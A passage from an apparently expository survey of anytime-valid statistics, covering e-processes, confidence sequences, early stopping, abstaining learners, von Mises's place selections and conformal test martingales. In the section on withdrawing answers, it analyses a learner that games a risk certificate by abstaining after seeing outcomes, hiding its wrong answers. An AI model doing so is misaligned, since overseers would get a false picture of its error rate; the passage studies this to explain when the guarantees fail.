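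So frequent looks alone are a weak reason to prefer betting. Better reasons are that the trial may run past its planned end, or that the samples are too small for normal approximations. The simulation probably also overstates the disadvantage of betting, because a constant stake does not adjust for the deadline at 200 patients. Bets designed for a known deadline should do better.

### What early stopping saves

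Molitor and colleagues used simulations to estimate how much early stopping could reduce sample sizes in conjoint experiments. In these surveys, respondents choose between profiles, such as two political candidates, whose attributes the researchers vary at random. The simulated data collection ended as soon as the confidence sequence for the effect of interest excluded zero, or at the planned sample size if it never did. With effects and sample sizes typical of published studies, the probability of stopping early was often at least 50 percent, and the average saving was often more than a quarter of the planned sample.

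How much of the sample early stopping saves depends on how cautiously the researchers planned. Suppose they chose a sample size that would give an ordinary test 80 percent power to detect the effect they assumed. If the true effect is 25 percent larger, stopping early saves more than 20 percent of the sample on average. If it is twice as large as they assumed, the average saving is close to 65 percent.

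These figures compare sample sizes and leave out the loss of power. If the effect is exactly as large as planned, a mixture tuned to the planned sample size excludes zero at the end with a probability of only about 41 percent, compared with 80 percent for the ordinary interval. If the effect is 25 percent larger, the probabilities are about 68 and 94 percent. If it is twice as large, both are above 99 percent, so the saving in sample size comes with almost no loss of power. The sequential method can also exclude zero before the end, which raises its overall chance of doing so somewhat.

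The paper also reanalyses a survey of 18,021 respondents in 15 European countries about asylum seekers. Of 27 estimated effects, the ordinary intervals exclude zero for 24 and the confidence sequences for 20. The four effects that only the ordinary intervals detected were marginal. The confidence sequences detected strong effects early. The asylum seeker's reason for migrating had a detectable effect after about 400 respondents, whereas an effect of coming from Syria took about 5,800.

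When a test stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, one end of the interval is still close to zero, so the learner knows the effect's direction but little about its size. A guarantee that holds at every stopping time does not prevent this. Molitor and colleagues therefore suggest stopping only once the interval has also narrowed to a chosen width.

### Sharper thresholds

Some of the lost precision comes from slack in Ville's inequality. In the clinical trial with 20 looks, the gambler rejected a true null hypothesis only 1.2 percent of the time, less than half the permitted rate. If she stops when she rejects or at the last patient, her expected final wealth under the null hypothesis is exactly 1. Trials in which she reached 40 contribute at least 0.012 × 40, or 0.48, of that. The slack is the other 0.52, which consists of overshoot beyond 40 and money she still held in trials that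 ended before she reached it.

Fischer and Ramdas's adjustment recovers part of the overshoot by changing the bets. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, keep the bets unchanged and lower the threshold. They fix a horizon T, run the same e-process on many independent datasets for which the null hypothesis is true, and record the peak wealth in each run. With 999 runs and α = 5 percent, the new threshold is the 950th smallest of these peaks. If the null hypothesis is true of the real data, the real data's peak is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability at most 5 percent.

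The argument doesn't require a formula for the distribution of the peak, but like group sequential designs, it works only over a limited horizon. It also requires data known to satisfy the null hypothesis, which must be simple or reducible to a simple one. The clinical trial doesn't meet this condition directly, because its null hypothesis allows any response rate common to both groups, and the distribution of the peak depends on that rate. The gain in speed is also limited, because waiting times grow only with the logarithm of the threshold.

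### Approximate validity

Another way to narrow the intervals is to accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit. Molitor and colleagues need one because the effects in their surveys are regression coefficients, and the usual models put no exact distribution behind them. They use an asymptotic e-process, a nonnegative process E_t for which some exact e-process E*_t satisfies

log E_t / log E*_t → 1 with probability 1.

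It serves the same purpose as the central limit theorem does for ordinary intervals. In large samples, their version is essentially the normal mixture above, with an estimated standard error in place of the known one. A researcher can compute it from standard regression output.

In their simulations with no true effects, they checked the results after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary p-values gave a false alarm in about 35 percent of runs, and the approximate method did so in fewer than 5 percent. But the method's definition sets no requirement at any particular sample size, so no theorem bounds the error at the early checks.

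Howard and colleagues had already tested a similar method, a normal mixture with an estimated variance. It kept the error rate within the limit for a fair coin, but its intervals were too narrow for a coin that lands heads 1% of the time, and the error rate exceeded the limit. An early run without heads makes the estimated variance far too small, and a confidence sequence fails if its interval misses the true value at any step. The empirical Bernstein interval kept the error rate within the limit on the same data and was only slightly wider in large samples. Survey choices between two profiles are much closer to the fair coin, and starting at the 100th respondent avoids the worst of the early estimates, but neither safeguard applies to a learner watching for rare events.

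## Abstaining round by round: information before and after the action

So far the learner has only watched flips and decided after each one whether to continue. A learner that answers questions can also decline one question and still answer the next. Whether a guarantee about its answers holds depends on when in the round it decides whether to decline.

### One round in order

Each round t has five steps:

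1. A question arrives.
2. The learner works out a prediction and, usually, how confident it is.
3. It answers with that prediction or abstains.
4. The outcome shows whether the prediction was right.
5. The learner adds the round to its record and may change how it predicts, abstains and bets.

Before the learner acts in round t, its information G_t consists of the record F_{t−1} of earlier rounds, the question, the prediction and any random draw it uses to decide whether to answer. Afterwards, its information F_t also includes the action and the outcome.

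| Decision | Latest information it may use |
|---|---|
| Whether to hold round t at all | F_{t−1} |
| Which rule for abstaining to apply in round t | F_{t−1} |
| Whether to answer this question, and how much to bet on the answer | G_t |
| How to predict, abstain and bet from round t + 1 on | F_t |

The second and third rows differ because setting a rule for decisions is a separate step from making one. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, describe a medical trial in the same order. The doctor sees a patient's history, chooses a treatment and then observes the result. Results from earlier patients may change the probabilities with which the doctor assigns treatments, but each patient's treatment also depends on that patient's own history.

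### A test of the risk when answering

Let A_t be 1 if the learner answers in round t and 0 if it abstains. Let L_t, between 0 and 1, be the loss from its prediction, for example 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The learner wants to show that its risk when answering is below some tolerated level r. The null hypothesis is therefore the opposite, that E[L_t | G_t] ≥ r on every round it answers. The gambler who bets against this hypothesis has the wealth

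W_t = (1 + λ_1 A_1 (r − L_1)) × … × (1 + λ_t A_t (r − L_t)),

where G_t determines both A_t and λ_t, and 0 ≤ λ_t ≤ 1/(1 − r). This is the earlier wealth process for bounded data with A_t added, and the upper limit on λ_t again keeps her out of debt.

To see that W is a supermartingale, suppose we know G_t. If the learner abstains, the new factor is 1. If it answers, the expected value of the new factor is

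1 + λ_t (r − E[L_t | G_t]),

which is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Either way E[W_t | G_t] ≤ W_{t−1}. Averaging over everything that G_t might turn out to be, given F_{t−1}, leaves E[W_t | F_{t−1}] ≤ W_{t−1}. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

The proof doesn't depend on why the learner answers. The learner may answer only questions about geography, decline ten questions after every mistake, or answer only when the gambler's wealth is low.

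With r = 0.2 and λ_t = 1, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.2, a wrong answer multiplies it by 0.2, and an abstention leaves it unchanged. If 5 percent of the learner's answers are wrong, the wealth reaches 20 after 32 to 35 answers on average. A learner that answers half the questions needs about twice as many rounds to reach 20 as one that answers all of them.

The factor A_t has to multiply r as well as L_t. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) tests the average loss over all rounds with factors of the form 1 + λ_t(r − L_t), and proves validity in the same way. If we entered abstentions there as rounds without loss, each would multiply the wealth by 1.2, and the learner could earn a certificate by declining 17 questions in a row. The test would still be valid, but for the average loss over all questions instead of the average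 over answered ones. Someone who guesses on one yes-or-no question in five and declines the rest is wrong on 10 percent of all questions but on half of the questions they answer.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, call the first figure marginal risk and the second selective risk, and they use the product with A_t for the second. Their null hypothesis is slightly different from the one above, because it averages over the questions that might arrive:

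E[A_t (L_t − r) | F_{t−1}] ≥ 0.

For this hypothesis the gambler has to choose λ_t before the question arrives, although A_t may still depend on the question. Suppose half the questions are easy and the learner always gets them right, while the other half are hard and it gets 40 percent of them wrong. It answers every question, so its average risk is exactly 0.2. A gambler who sees each question first can choose to bet only on the easy ones, and her wealth passes 20 at the seventeenth easy question. This correctly refutes the claim that every answer carries a risk of at least 0.2, but it gives her no evidence that the average risk is below 0.2.

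The mirror version raises an alarm when the risk is too high. Its null hypothesis is that E[L_t | G_t] ≤ r whenever the learner answers, and its factors are

1 + λ_t A_t (L_t − r), with 0 ≤ λ_t ≤ 1/r.

The proof is the same with the signs reversed. With r = 0.2 and λ_t = 1, a wrong answer now multiplies the wealth by 1.8 and a right one by 0.8. If the learner guesses on yes-or-no questions, the test raises the alarm after 16 to 20 answers on average. A learner can run both tests at once. Until one of them reaches its threshold, we don't know whether the learner's risk is above or below r.

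### Withdrawing an answer after the outcome

The guesser can cheat by abstaining after it sees the outcome. Suppose it answers every yes-or-no question by flipping a coin and withdraws each wrong answer, so that the record shows abstentions and no losses. With r = 0.2 and λ = 1, each remaining answer multiplies the wealth by 1.2, so the wealth after 17 of them is 1.2^17, or about 22. The guesser gets its certificate after 34 questions on average, although its true risk is one half.

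In each round its wealth grows by a factor of

½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1 = 1.1

on average, compared with 0.7 if it let its wrong answers stand. The proof no longer applies because G_t does not determine A_t. Given G_t, the expected loss is one half. Given that the answer is still on the record after the outcome, the expected loss is zero.

Much less cheating is enough. If a learner with a risk of exactly 0.2 withdraws one in ten of its wrong answers, its recorded risk falls to 0.184, and a gambler who makes small enough bets is certain to reach 20 eventually. Even an evaluator acting in good faith lets the outcome decide which rounds count if they look for faulty questions only among those the learner got wrong and drop the ones they find.

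The learner may work out an answer and withhold it if unsure, because its uncertainty is part of G_t. It may also use an automatic checker and withhold every answer that fails, if the verdict arrives before it has to release the answer. Khosravi and Huo place the checker's verdict before the release decision in their description of a round, but their rule for abstaining does not use it. This leaves open why an operator would not filter on the verdict directly. Their test is more useful if the verdict arrives too late for such filtering.

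### Which rounds count when the learner stops

Stopping for good at τ is the same as abstaining in every round after τ. We can include this in the product only if the learner can tell whether round t still counts before the question arrives. It can, because F_{t−1} determines whether τ ≤ t − 1, as in the proof of the optional stopping theorem. We can therefore multiply A_t by 1 if τ ≥ t and by 0 otherwise, and the proof still holds.

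Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, use the same fact to study overfitting. In their analysis every round has a pair of observations. A fair coin selects one for the learner to train on, and the other serves only as a comparison. Overfitting shows up as a higher loss on the observations that the learner did not train on. Their Theorem 9 concerns a stopping time that never exceeds some fixed N, with losses between 0 and 1. It bounds the expected gap between the two total losses up to τ by

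2 × (√(2I_1) + … + √(2I_N)).

Here I_t is the mutual information between the coin and the learner's loss on the first observation of the pair, given the record and both observations. It measures how much information that loss gives about which observation the learner trained on. The theorem assumes that, given the past, swapping the two observations would not change their joint distribution.

In Remark 2 they point out that the decision to include round t must come before that round's coin. A stopping rule that inspected the comparison observation would fall outside the theorem. Their learner can also decide, after seeing a question, whether to request its correct label. F_{t−1} does not determine that decision, so their general theorem doesn't cover it. They prove this case separately, using the fact that the learner decides before it sees the label.

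Theorem 9 bounds total losses, but according to the paper, an average over a random number of rounds needs its own argument. For example, suppose the guesser stops after its first answer if that answer is right, and otherwise after its second. It gives 1.5 answers on average and makes 0.75 mistakes on average, which is half. But its error rate is 0 with probability 1/2, 50 percent with probability 1/4 and 100 percent with probability 1/4, so the expected error rate is 37.5 percent. The distortion comes from dividing by a number of answers that depends on the results, even though no outcome influenced the decision to count its own round.

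### Von Mises's place selections and Ville's objection

The requirement that a selection use only earlier outcomes is older than the theory of martingales. Richard von Mises built it into his definition of probability in 1919. He assigned probabilities only to a "collective", an infinite sequence in which the proportion of each outcome approaches a limit, and that limit stays the same in every infinite subsequence picked out by a "place selection". A place selection decides for each trial whether to include it, and its main restriction, according to *Randomness* (2015), is that it may not use the outcome of that trial. It can include every toss that follows three heads, but not every toss that lands heads. The guesser who withdraws its wrong answers breaks this restriction.

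*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) describes the second property as von Mises's way of ruling out gambling systems, meaning that nobody can change the odds by choosing which trials to bet on.

One early objection was that no sequence of tosses could meet this standard, because for any sequence there is a rule that lists the positions of its heads. That rule never mentions an outcome, yet it selects only heads. According to *Introduction to foundations of probability and randomness (for students in physics)* (2014), Alonzo Church proposed to admit only selections that an algorithm can compute. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) reports a more general answer from Wald, who showed that for any countable set of selection rules, there are sequences that satisfy von Mises's definition. The abstention test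 avoids the difficulty because the learner's rule is fixed first and the probability is over the sequences that might follow.

Ville raised a deeper objection in 1939. He proved that for any countable set of place selections, there is a sequence that passes all of them, with the proportion of heads approaching one half, but in which heads never fall behind tails. For a fair coin, the probability that heads never fall behind is 8 percent over 100 tosses, 0.8 percent over 10,000 tosses, and zero over an infinite sequence of tosses.

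A gambler can get rich on such a sequence. She starts with one euro and bets one euro on heads at every toss, and she never goes broke because heads never fall behind tails. If the set of place selections includes, for every k, the rule "include the toss whenever heads lead by k", her wealth must also grow without limit. Otherwise some lead would recur infinitely often, and from some point on, every toss made at the lowest such lead would land heads. The proportion of heads among the tosses selected by the rule for that lead would then tend to one, not one half. Von Mises's criterion does not detect her profit because it compares only proportions, and her profit per toss shrinks to zero.

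*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* notes that a gambler who only chooses which trials to bet on may fail where one who also varies the amount and the side succeeds. Ville introduced martingales into probability theory to improve on von Mises's collective, according to *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness* (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, 2009). In the abstention product, A_t is the place selection, extended to take account of the current question, and λ_t is the stake that von Mises left out.

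### Risk on the answers given and on the questions declined

A certificate from the product test refutes the claim that the risk was at least r on every answered round, which may be less than the learner needs if the risk changes over time. For example, a learner that answers 17 easy questions correctly and guesses on every later one gets its certificate just before it starts guessing.

A bound on the average is more useful here. Let ρ_t = E[L_t | G_t] be the true risk of the answer in round t, and let N_t be the number of answers so far. The straight-line bound behind confidence sequences still holds if we count only the answered rounds. For losses between 0 and 1 and any fixed λ > 0, it states that, with probability at least 1 − α and for every t at once,

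sum of (ρ_s − L_s) over the answered rounds < ln(1/α)/λ + λN_t/8.

With α = 5 percent and λ = 0.49, the average true risk of the first 100 answers is at most 12.2 percentage points above the observed error rate. Five mistakes in 100 answers therefore put the average risk at 17.2 percent or less. The bound holds however the learner chose its questions and whenever it stops, so it remains valid when the number of answers is random. Khosravi and Huo prove a related bound on the observed error rate, under an assumption about how stable the risk is. In both cases the margin shrinks as the learner gives more answers, and declining questions does not narrow it.

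The bound covers only the questions that the learner answered. If the learner answered 100 questions and declined 900, the bound would be the same 17.2 percent whether it would have got all 900 right or all of them wrong. The bound also applies only to the average risk, so the risk for a particular kind of question can be higher. If the learner answers 90 easy questions with a risk of 2 percent and ten hard ones with a risk of 32 percent, the average risk is 5 percent, but someone who asks only hard questions faces more than six times that.

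The freedom to choose when to predict can lower risk a great deal, even if the data follow no known distribution. *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) studies a "selective prediction" game in which a forecaster sees n numbers between 0 and 1, one at a time. Once, at a moment it chooses, it predicts the average of the next stretch of numbers, whose length it also chooses. Andrew Drucker showed in 2013 that the forecaster's expected squared error can shrink in proportion to 1/log n, even if an adversary wrote the sequence. The forecaster picks a time scale at random and predicts that the next stretch will have the same average as the last one. This works because a long sequence cannot keep changing at every scale. The low error applies only to the one forecast it chose to make; if the numbers were fair coin flips and it had to predict each one, it could not get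 its expected squared error below 1/4.

Liu and Qiao show that the advantage can disappear if the forecaster may predict only at certain moments. If the permitted moments come after 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, ... numbers, with each gap twice as long as the last, the error stays above a fixed constant however long the sequence is. An adversary can fill each gap with either all zeros or all ones, chosen at random, so the earlier numbers don't help the forecaster predict the next gap.

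### When abstaining also hides the outcome

An abstention contributes a factor of 1 whatever the outcome would have been, so the product test doesn't use outcomes from declined questions. The guarantee still holds if abstaining hides those outcomes, but the learner then can't find out whether it could safely answer more questions.

Khosravi and Huo's method tests 15 versions of a rule for abstaining, from strict to permissive, and the learner uses the most permissive version whose wealth has reached its threshold. For a total error of 5 percent, that threshold is about 494 instead of 20, which roughly doubles the number of answers needed. All the wealth processes start at 1, so the learner begins by declining everything. It can start answering only because the checker also marks the answers the learner withholds. If abstaining hid those verdicts, the wealth would stay at 1 and the learner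 would never answer.

The learner may abstain even when every verdict is available. In 480 simulated runs on eight sets of test questions, the method never exceeded its risk limit, and it answered 53 percent of the questions on average at the limits the paper highlights. However, it declined every question in nine of the 16 deliberately unfavourable orderings the paper reports, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the method keeps answering in every setting tested.

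One remedy is to check some declined questions at random. In Xu and colleagues' version, the learner sees the question, sets a probability q_t of obtaining the outcome, and lets a random draw decide. If it obtains the outcome, the loss enters the product as L_t/q_t, and otherwise as 0. Averaged over the draw, this value is L_t, so the test remains valid. The probability must never fall below some minimum, because dividing by a small q_t makes a loss much larger and the bets have to allow for it. With r = 0.2 and a minimum of 10 percent, the largest permitted λ is 0.10 instead of 1.25. If the learner makes no mistakes and checks a tenth of the questions, it needs 149 rounds instead of 14 to reach 20, but only about 15 outcomes, nearly the same number as before.

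If a learner always declines a certain kind of question, q_t is zero for those questions and reweighting cannot help. Similarly, the method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues for medical trials can evaluate a treatment policy only if the trial had some chance of taking every action that the policy might take. This excludes trials that choose each treatment by a deterministic rule, but the chance may be very small. In their example, most patients get a new treatment with probability 1/5 and a high-risk group gets it with probability 1/1000, so the results of treated patients get weights of 5 and 1,000. The width of their confidence sequences depends on the observed variance rather than the largest weight, so a few extreme weights need not make the estimate imprecise.

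Random checks are not always possible. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, consider a learner that gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only when it answers, while an adversary chooses the questions. Each round, the learner draws a threshold at random from a list of H thresholds and answers if its confidence reaches that threshold. One reaction can give it information about many thresholds. A thumbs-down on an answer with a confidence of 0.7 counts against every threshold up to 0.7, since each would have led to the same answer. Over T rounds, this reduces the bound on regret, the extra loss compared with the best single threshold in hindsight, from the order of √(T H ln H) to √(T ln H), a factor of ten with 100 thresholds.

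This implies that the number of wrong answers exceeds r times the number of answers by at most the order of √T. Unlike the time-uniform bounds, this one is for a horizon T that the learner uses to tune the method. It is also weak for a learner that rarely answers. An excess of 100 mistakes over 10,000 rounds adds one percentage point to the error rate if the learner answered every question, but 20 points if it answered only 500.

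A learner that abstains too often also fails, and Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, count both mistakes and wrongful abstentions. In their model, questions arrive independently from an unknown distribution, but an adversary may replace as many of them as it likes. Abstaining on a genuine question counts as an error, but abstaining on a planted one does not. The right answers always follow one fixed rule from a known class. For classes of limited complexity, and an adversary that plans its questions in advance, their algorithm keeps both mistakes and wrongful abstentions over T rounds to the order of T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Yu and Blanchard also show that some trade-off is unavoidable by proving that, for one simple class and a million rounds, some adversary can cause any given learner at least 31 expected mistakes or at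 least 500 expected wrongful abstentions.

In a "censored" variant, the learner sees the right answer only if it made a prediction, and a modified algorithm achieves nearly the same guarantees. This is largely because the model assumes that a fixed rule determines the right answers, without noise, even on planted questions. Each time the learner predicts, it can therefore permanently rule out every candidate rule that disagrees with the outcome.

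## When the stopping rule sees more than the test does

A guarantee "at every stopping time" covers every stopping time of a particular filtration. Some tests compute their evidence only from summaries of the data. Their guarantee covers a learner who sees only those summaries, but it can fail for one who also looks at the raw data.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that coin flips are independent, with the same unknown probability p of heads each time. HT and TH then have the same probability, p(1 − p), so a gambler can bet on HT against TH at even odds without knowing p. She takes the flips two at a time and bets all her wealth on HT for each pair. HT doubles her wealth, TH reduces it to zero, and HH and TT leave it unchanged. Her wealth is a test martingale with respect to the record of complete pairs.

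Now let her watch single flips and stop in the middle of a pair. If the first flip is tails, the second can only hurt her, so she stops with the 1 she started with. If it is heads, the second can only help her, so she waits for it. With a fair coin she ends with an average of

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25.

Her rule is a stopping time with respect to the record of flips but not the record of pairs, which is still empty after a single flip.

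### Why a test would discard information

The pair bets can detect that the order of the flips matters. If the coin lands HTHTHTHTHT, the gambler's wealth reaches 32 after ten flips. No test martingale that follows every flip can do this, because a bet on one flip that is safe against every p can never increase wealth, as an earlier section showed. More generally, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues prove in *Testing exchangeability* (2021) that when the null hypothesis is that the flips are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, no test supermartingale that follows every flip can ever rise.

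A process that is a supermartingale for every constant heads probability p can never rise, because the supermartingale condition constrains only one step at a time. The process is therefore also a supermartingale for a coin whose p changes before each flip in any way that depends on the past. If p is always 0 or 1, the coin produces a fixed sequence with certainty, so the expected next value of the process is its actual next value, which cannot exceed the current one. This holds for every sequence, since p can be chosen to produce any of them.

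Ramdas and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to hide some information from the gambler, as the pair bets do. The other is to run many games in parallel and report the poorest gambler's wealth, as universal inference does. This gives an e-process that is valid even when the stopping rule uses the full record. *Testing exchangeability* applied an e-process of this kind to 4,404 days of rainfall in North London and rejected the hypothesis that the order of wet and dry days carries no information.

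Hiding information is still useful, because the two approaches detect different things. The e-process used on the rainfall data tests whether each outcome depends on the previous one, so it can miss a brief change in p. For some null hypotheses, such as the independence of two measurements, every useful e-process known discards information. Ramdas and colleagues trace the idea to Alan Turing, who remarked around 1941 that it may be better to base an estimate on part of the evidence when the whole is too hard to handle.

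### Conformal test martingales

The best-known tests that discard information are conformal test martingales. Vovk reported in *Testing randomness* (2019) that all known methods for testing exchangeability as the data arrive were based on them, which was true until the parallel-games e-process appeared. According to *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024), a conformal test martingale combines a way to score how unusual each observation is compared with the others so far with a strategy for betting on the results.

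The scores give each new observation a rank among all the observations so far, with ties broken at random. Dividing the rank by the number of observations gives a "conformal p-value" between 0 and 1. If the observations are independent and come from one distribution, the conformal p-values are independent and uniform, whatever that distribution is. A gambler can therefore bet on them at known odds. Her wealth is a test martingale with respect to the record of conformal p-values, which does not include the observations themselves.

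In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas tested what happens when the stopping rule uses the observations. They drew independent zeros and ones with a 0.3 chance of a one, so the null hypothesis was true. Their ranking gives ones low conformal p-values, uniform between 0 and f, and zeros high p-values, uniform between f and 1, where f is the share of ones so far, including the new draw. Their gambler bets on high p-values, multiplying her wealth by ½ + s after a p-value of s. They stopped each run at the first five zeros in a row, which takes about 16.5 draws on average.

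Over 10,000 runs, the conformal test martingale averaged 1.39 at the stopping time, with a margin of 0.017, which exceeds the maximum average of 1 allowed for an e-process. The universal inference e-process averaged 0.25 on the same data.

Two draws are enough to show why. The first p-value is uniform whether the draw is a one or a zero, so it says nothing about which came up. Someone who sees the draw knows more. After a one, the second draw multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.175 on average, and after a zero by 0.925. Weighted by their probabilities these average to exactly 1, so the bet is fair to anyone who sees only p-values. A learner who sees the draws can stop after a zero and continue after a one, which gives

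0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.175 = 1.05.

The same thing happens later in the sequence. After n draws with h ones, the next draw multiplies her wealth on average by

1 + (h − 0.3n)/(2(n + 1)).

Her next bet is favourable when there have been more ones than expected and unfavourable when there have been fewer. A sequence without five zeros in a row tends to have extra ones, so under this rule she keeps betting while the bets tend to be favourable and stops after a run of zeros, when they tend to be unfavourable. For example, if the first five draws are all zeros, she would lose 12.5 percent on average on the next bet.

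The size of the problem depends on the bets. Choe and Ramdas also tried a version that splits its money among bets on high values, bets on low values and no bet. Their simulations showed no excess above 1 for this version, but no theorem guarantees this for other stopping rules.

### The t-test with an unknown spread

The t-test checks whether normally distributed measurements have mean zero when their standard deviation σ is unknown. The null hypothesis contains one distribution for each σ. To remove σ, a sequential version of the test divides every observation by the absolute value of the first. These ratios have the same distribution for every σ, so their likelihood ratio is a test martingale with respect to the record of ratios. That record includes the sign of the first observation but not its size.

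A stopping rule that depends on the size of the observations can exploit this. Suppose the learner stops after one observation, or after two if the first has an absolute value between 0.44 and 1.70. If σ is 1, the evidence at the stop averages about 1.19, according to a calculation by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues that Choe and Ramdas report. Two observations count as strong evidence against a zero mean when they are close to each other, which is more likely when the first has an ordinary size than when it is tiny or huge.

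The rule works because the learner knows how large observations usually are, although the test treats σ as unknown. The null hypothesis includes σ = 1, so the guarantee has to cover this rule. The case is plausible, since a laboratory that has used the same instrument for years knows roughly how much its readings vary.

### What still holds in a finer record

The bound on false alarms still holds when the stopping rule uses information that the test does not. Whether wealth ever reaches 20 depends only on the data and the bets, so watching more closely cannot change the probability that it does. Howard and colleagues showed that a bound on the probability of ever being in error also holds at every random time, and a stopping time in a finer record is a random time. Choe and Ramdas conclude that sequential tests, p-values that hold at every stopping time, and confidence sequences all carry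 over unchanged to any finer record.

Only the bound on average evidence can fail, so the problem matters to a learner that combines evidence but not to one that runs a single test and rejects at 20. With valid e-values, a gambler may carry her wealth from one experiment into the next. Suppose she does this with the pair bets and ends each experiment by the rule that gave 1.25. Each experiment ends with T or HH, which leave her wealth unchanged, or with HT, which doubles it, so her wealth never falls. With a fair coin, her wealth is certain to pass 20 eventually, after 20 experiments on average, so the probability of a false alarm is 1.

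Averaging causes a milder problem. A learner might average a conformal test martingale and a universal inference e-process to detect both changes in p and dependence on the previous outcome. If the average reaches 20, at least one of the two has reached 20, and the probability of that under the null hypothesis is at most 10 percent. The usual 5 percent bound does not follow, because the average is not an e-process in the full record.

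### Adjusters and their cost

Choe and Ramdas repair the evidence with an adjuster, a function applied to the highest wealth so far, m. An adjuster A never decreases as m grows, and it satisfies

∫ A(m)/m² dm ≤ 1, with the integral running from 1 to infinity.

The condition comes from Ville's inequality. Under the null hypothesis, the highest wealth reaches x with probability at most 1/x. In the worst case, this probability equals 1/x for every x above 1, so the highest wealth has density 1/m². The integral of A(m)/m² is the average of A(m) in that case. The bound on the highest wealth holds in every record, so the adjusted evidence is also an e-process in every finer record.

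The simplest example is √m/2, the conversion that earlier turned a peak of 100 into 5. For large m this loses a great deal, because it keeps only the square root. A sharper adjuster is

(m − 1 − ln m)/(ln m)²,

which divides large values by little more than the square of their logarithm. A third, 2m/(ln m)², is about twice as large as this for big m, but it has to report 0 until m reaches 7.4.

| Highest wealth | √m/2 | Sharper adjuster | Adjuster that starts at 0 |
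|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 41.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 5,239 | 10,478 |

The sharper adjuster overtakes the square root only at a wealth of about 235. As before, the learner must choose one in advance.

In the experiment with five zeros, the sharper adjuster lowered the conformal average from 1.39 to 0.60. The learner can then safely average the adjusted process with universal inference. Choe and Ramdas used this approach to test whether days of unusually large price movements in the S&P 500 came at random from 2019 to 2023. The universal inference part grew around March 2020 and the conformal part grew in 2022, so the average reflected both episodes.

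In simulations to measure the loss of power, the chance of drawing a one switched between 0.3 and 0.5 every 100 draws. At the 10 percent level, the adjusted average rejected the null hypothesis within 2,000 draws in 65 percent of runs. The unadjusted average, which has no guarantee at that level, rejected it in 84 percent. With larger switches, both rejected it in every run.

Choe and Ramdas also prove a partial converse. Any function of the highest wealth that turns every e-process, for every null hypothesis, into one that is valid in every finer record must satisfy the adjuster's condition. A learner must meet the same condition to report its highest past wealth instead of its current wealth. This makes sense because the finest conceivable record includes the future, and a stopping rule that uses it can do no better than stop at the peak.

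The theorem covers only functions of the highest wealth that must work for every problem, so a method designed for one problem may give up less evidence. Corenflos (2026) finds a case where the difference is large in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*. The null hypothesis is that normal data have variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the alternative is a smaller variance s². The test compares each observation with the average of the earlier ones, so the unknown mean cancels. A stopping rule based on the raw data can also use the distance between the running average and the true mean, which can raise the average evidence above 1.

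Dividing the evidence by a number that grows roughly like (ln T)^(1 − s²) is enough to restore its guarantee at every stopping time up to T. Corenflos proves that no method that stays close to the best possible evidence at every sample size up to T can achieve a slower rate. For s = 0.7 and T = 100,000, the divisor is still below 2.2, a loss of about as much evidence as seven or eight observations provide. The sharper general adjuster would divide typical evidence by about 10,000 after 1,000 observations, a loss of about 90 observations' worth. If the alternative has a larger variance than the null hypothesis, a divisor of s is always enough. Corenflos expects the iterated logarithm to appear in the t-test as well, but has not proved it.

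### News, a colleague's data and leaks

Information outside the experiment can also influence when a learner stops, which is harmless if that information is independent of the data under the null hypothesis. Suppose the learner tosses a second coin to choose between two stopping rules. The evidence averages at most 1 under each rule, so its average over the toss is also at most 1. The same reasoning covers unrelated news, a budget cut or a researcher's holiday.

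The guarantee is then an average over the outside events and may not hold for each of them. *Competitive optimality in testing by betting via Bell-Cover randomization* (2026) shows this for a lottery that multiplies the evidence. For example, suppose a fair coin toss before the experiment multiplies all later evidence by either 0.5 or 1.5. The evidence remains an e-process even if the stopping rule uses the result of the toss. With a threshold of 20, the bound on the probability of a false alarm is 2.5 percent if the multiplier is 0.5 and 7.5 percent if it is 1.5, which averages 5 percent.

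A colleague's flips of the same coin are also harmless if they are separate from the learner's. They may reveal p, but p is a fixed number under each distribution in the null hypothesis, and the learner's future flips are independent of the colleague's. Extra information is harmful only when it changes the probabilities of outcomes on which bets are still open, as it does when the colleague has already seen some of the learner's future observations.

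Ordinary news can have the same effect if results take time to arrive. Suppose that on Monday a gambler bets on whether it will rain on Wednesday. Tuesday's weather changes the odds while her bet is still open, just as the first flip of a pair did. Choe and Ramdas discuss this problem for comparisons of two forecasters who predict two days ahead, and solve it by keeping one process for the odd days and another for the even days, adjusting each, and averaging the results.

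A leak of future outcomes can raise the average wealth at the stopping time without limit. Suppose a gambler stakes everything on heads at each flip of a fair coin. A learner that always knows the next flip can stop when the gambler's wealth peaks, and with n flips that peak averages 1 + n/2, as calculated earlier. But the bound on false alarms still holds, and adjusted evidence still averages at most 1, because the leak affected only the decision to stop.

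No adjuster helps if leaked information affects the bets or the choice of which rounds count. Wealth can then grow without any risk, as it did for the guesser who withdrew its wrong answers.

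## Stopping for good, with an answer or without one

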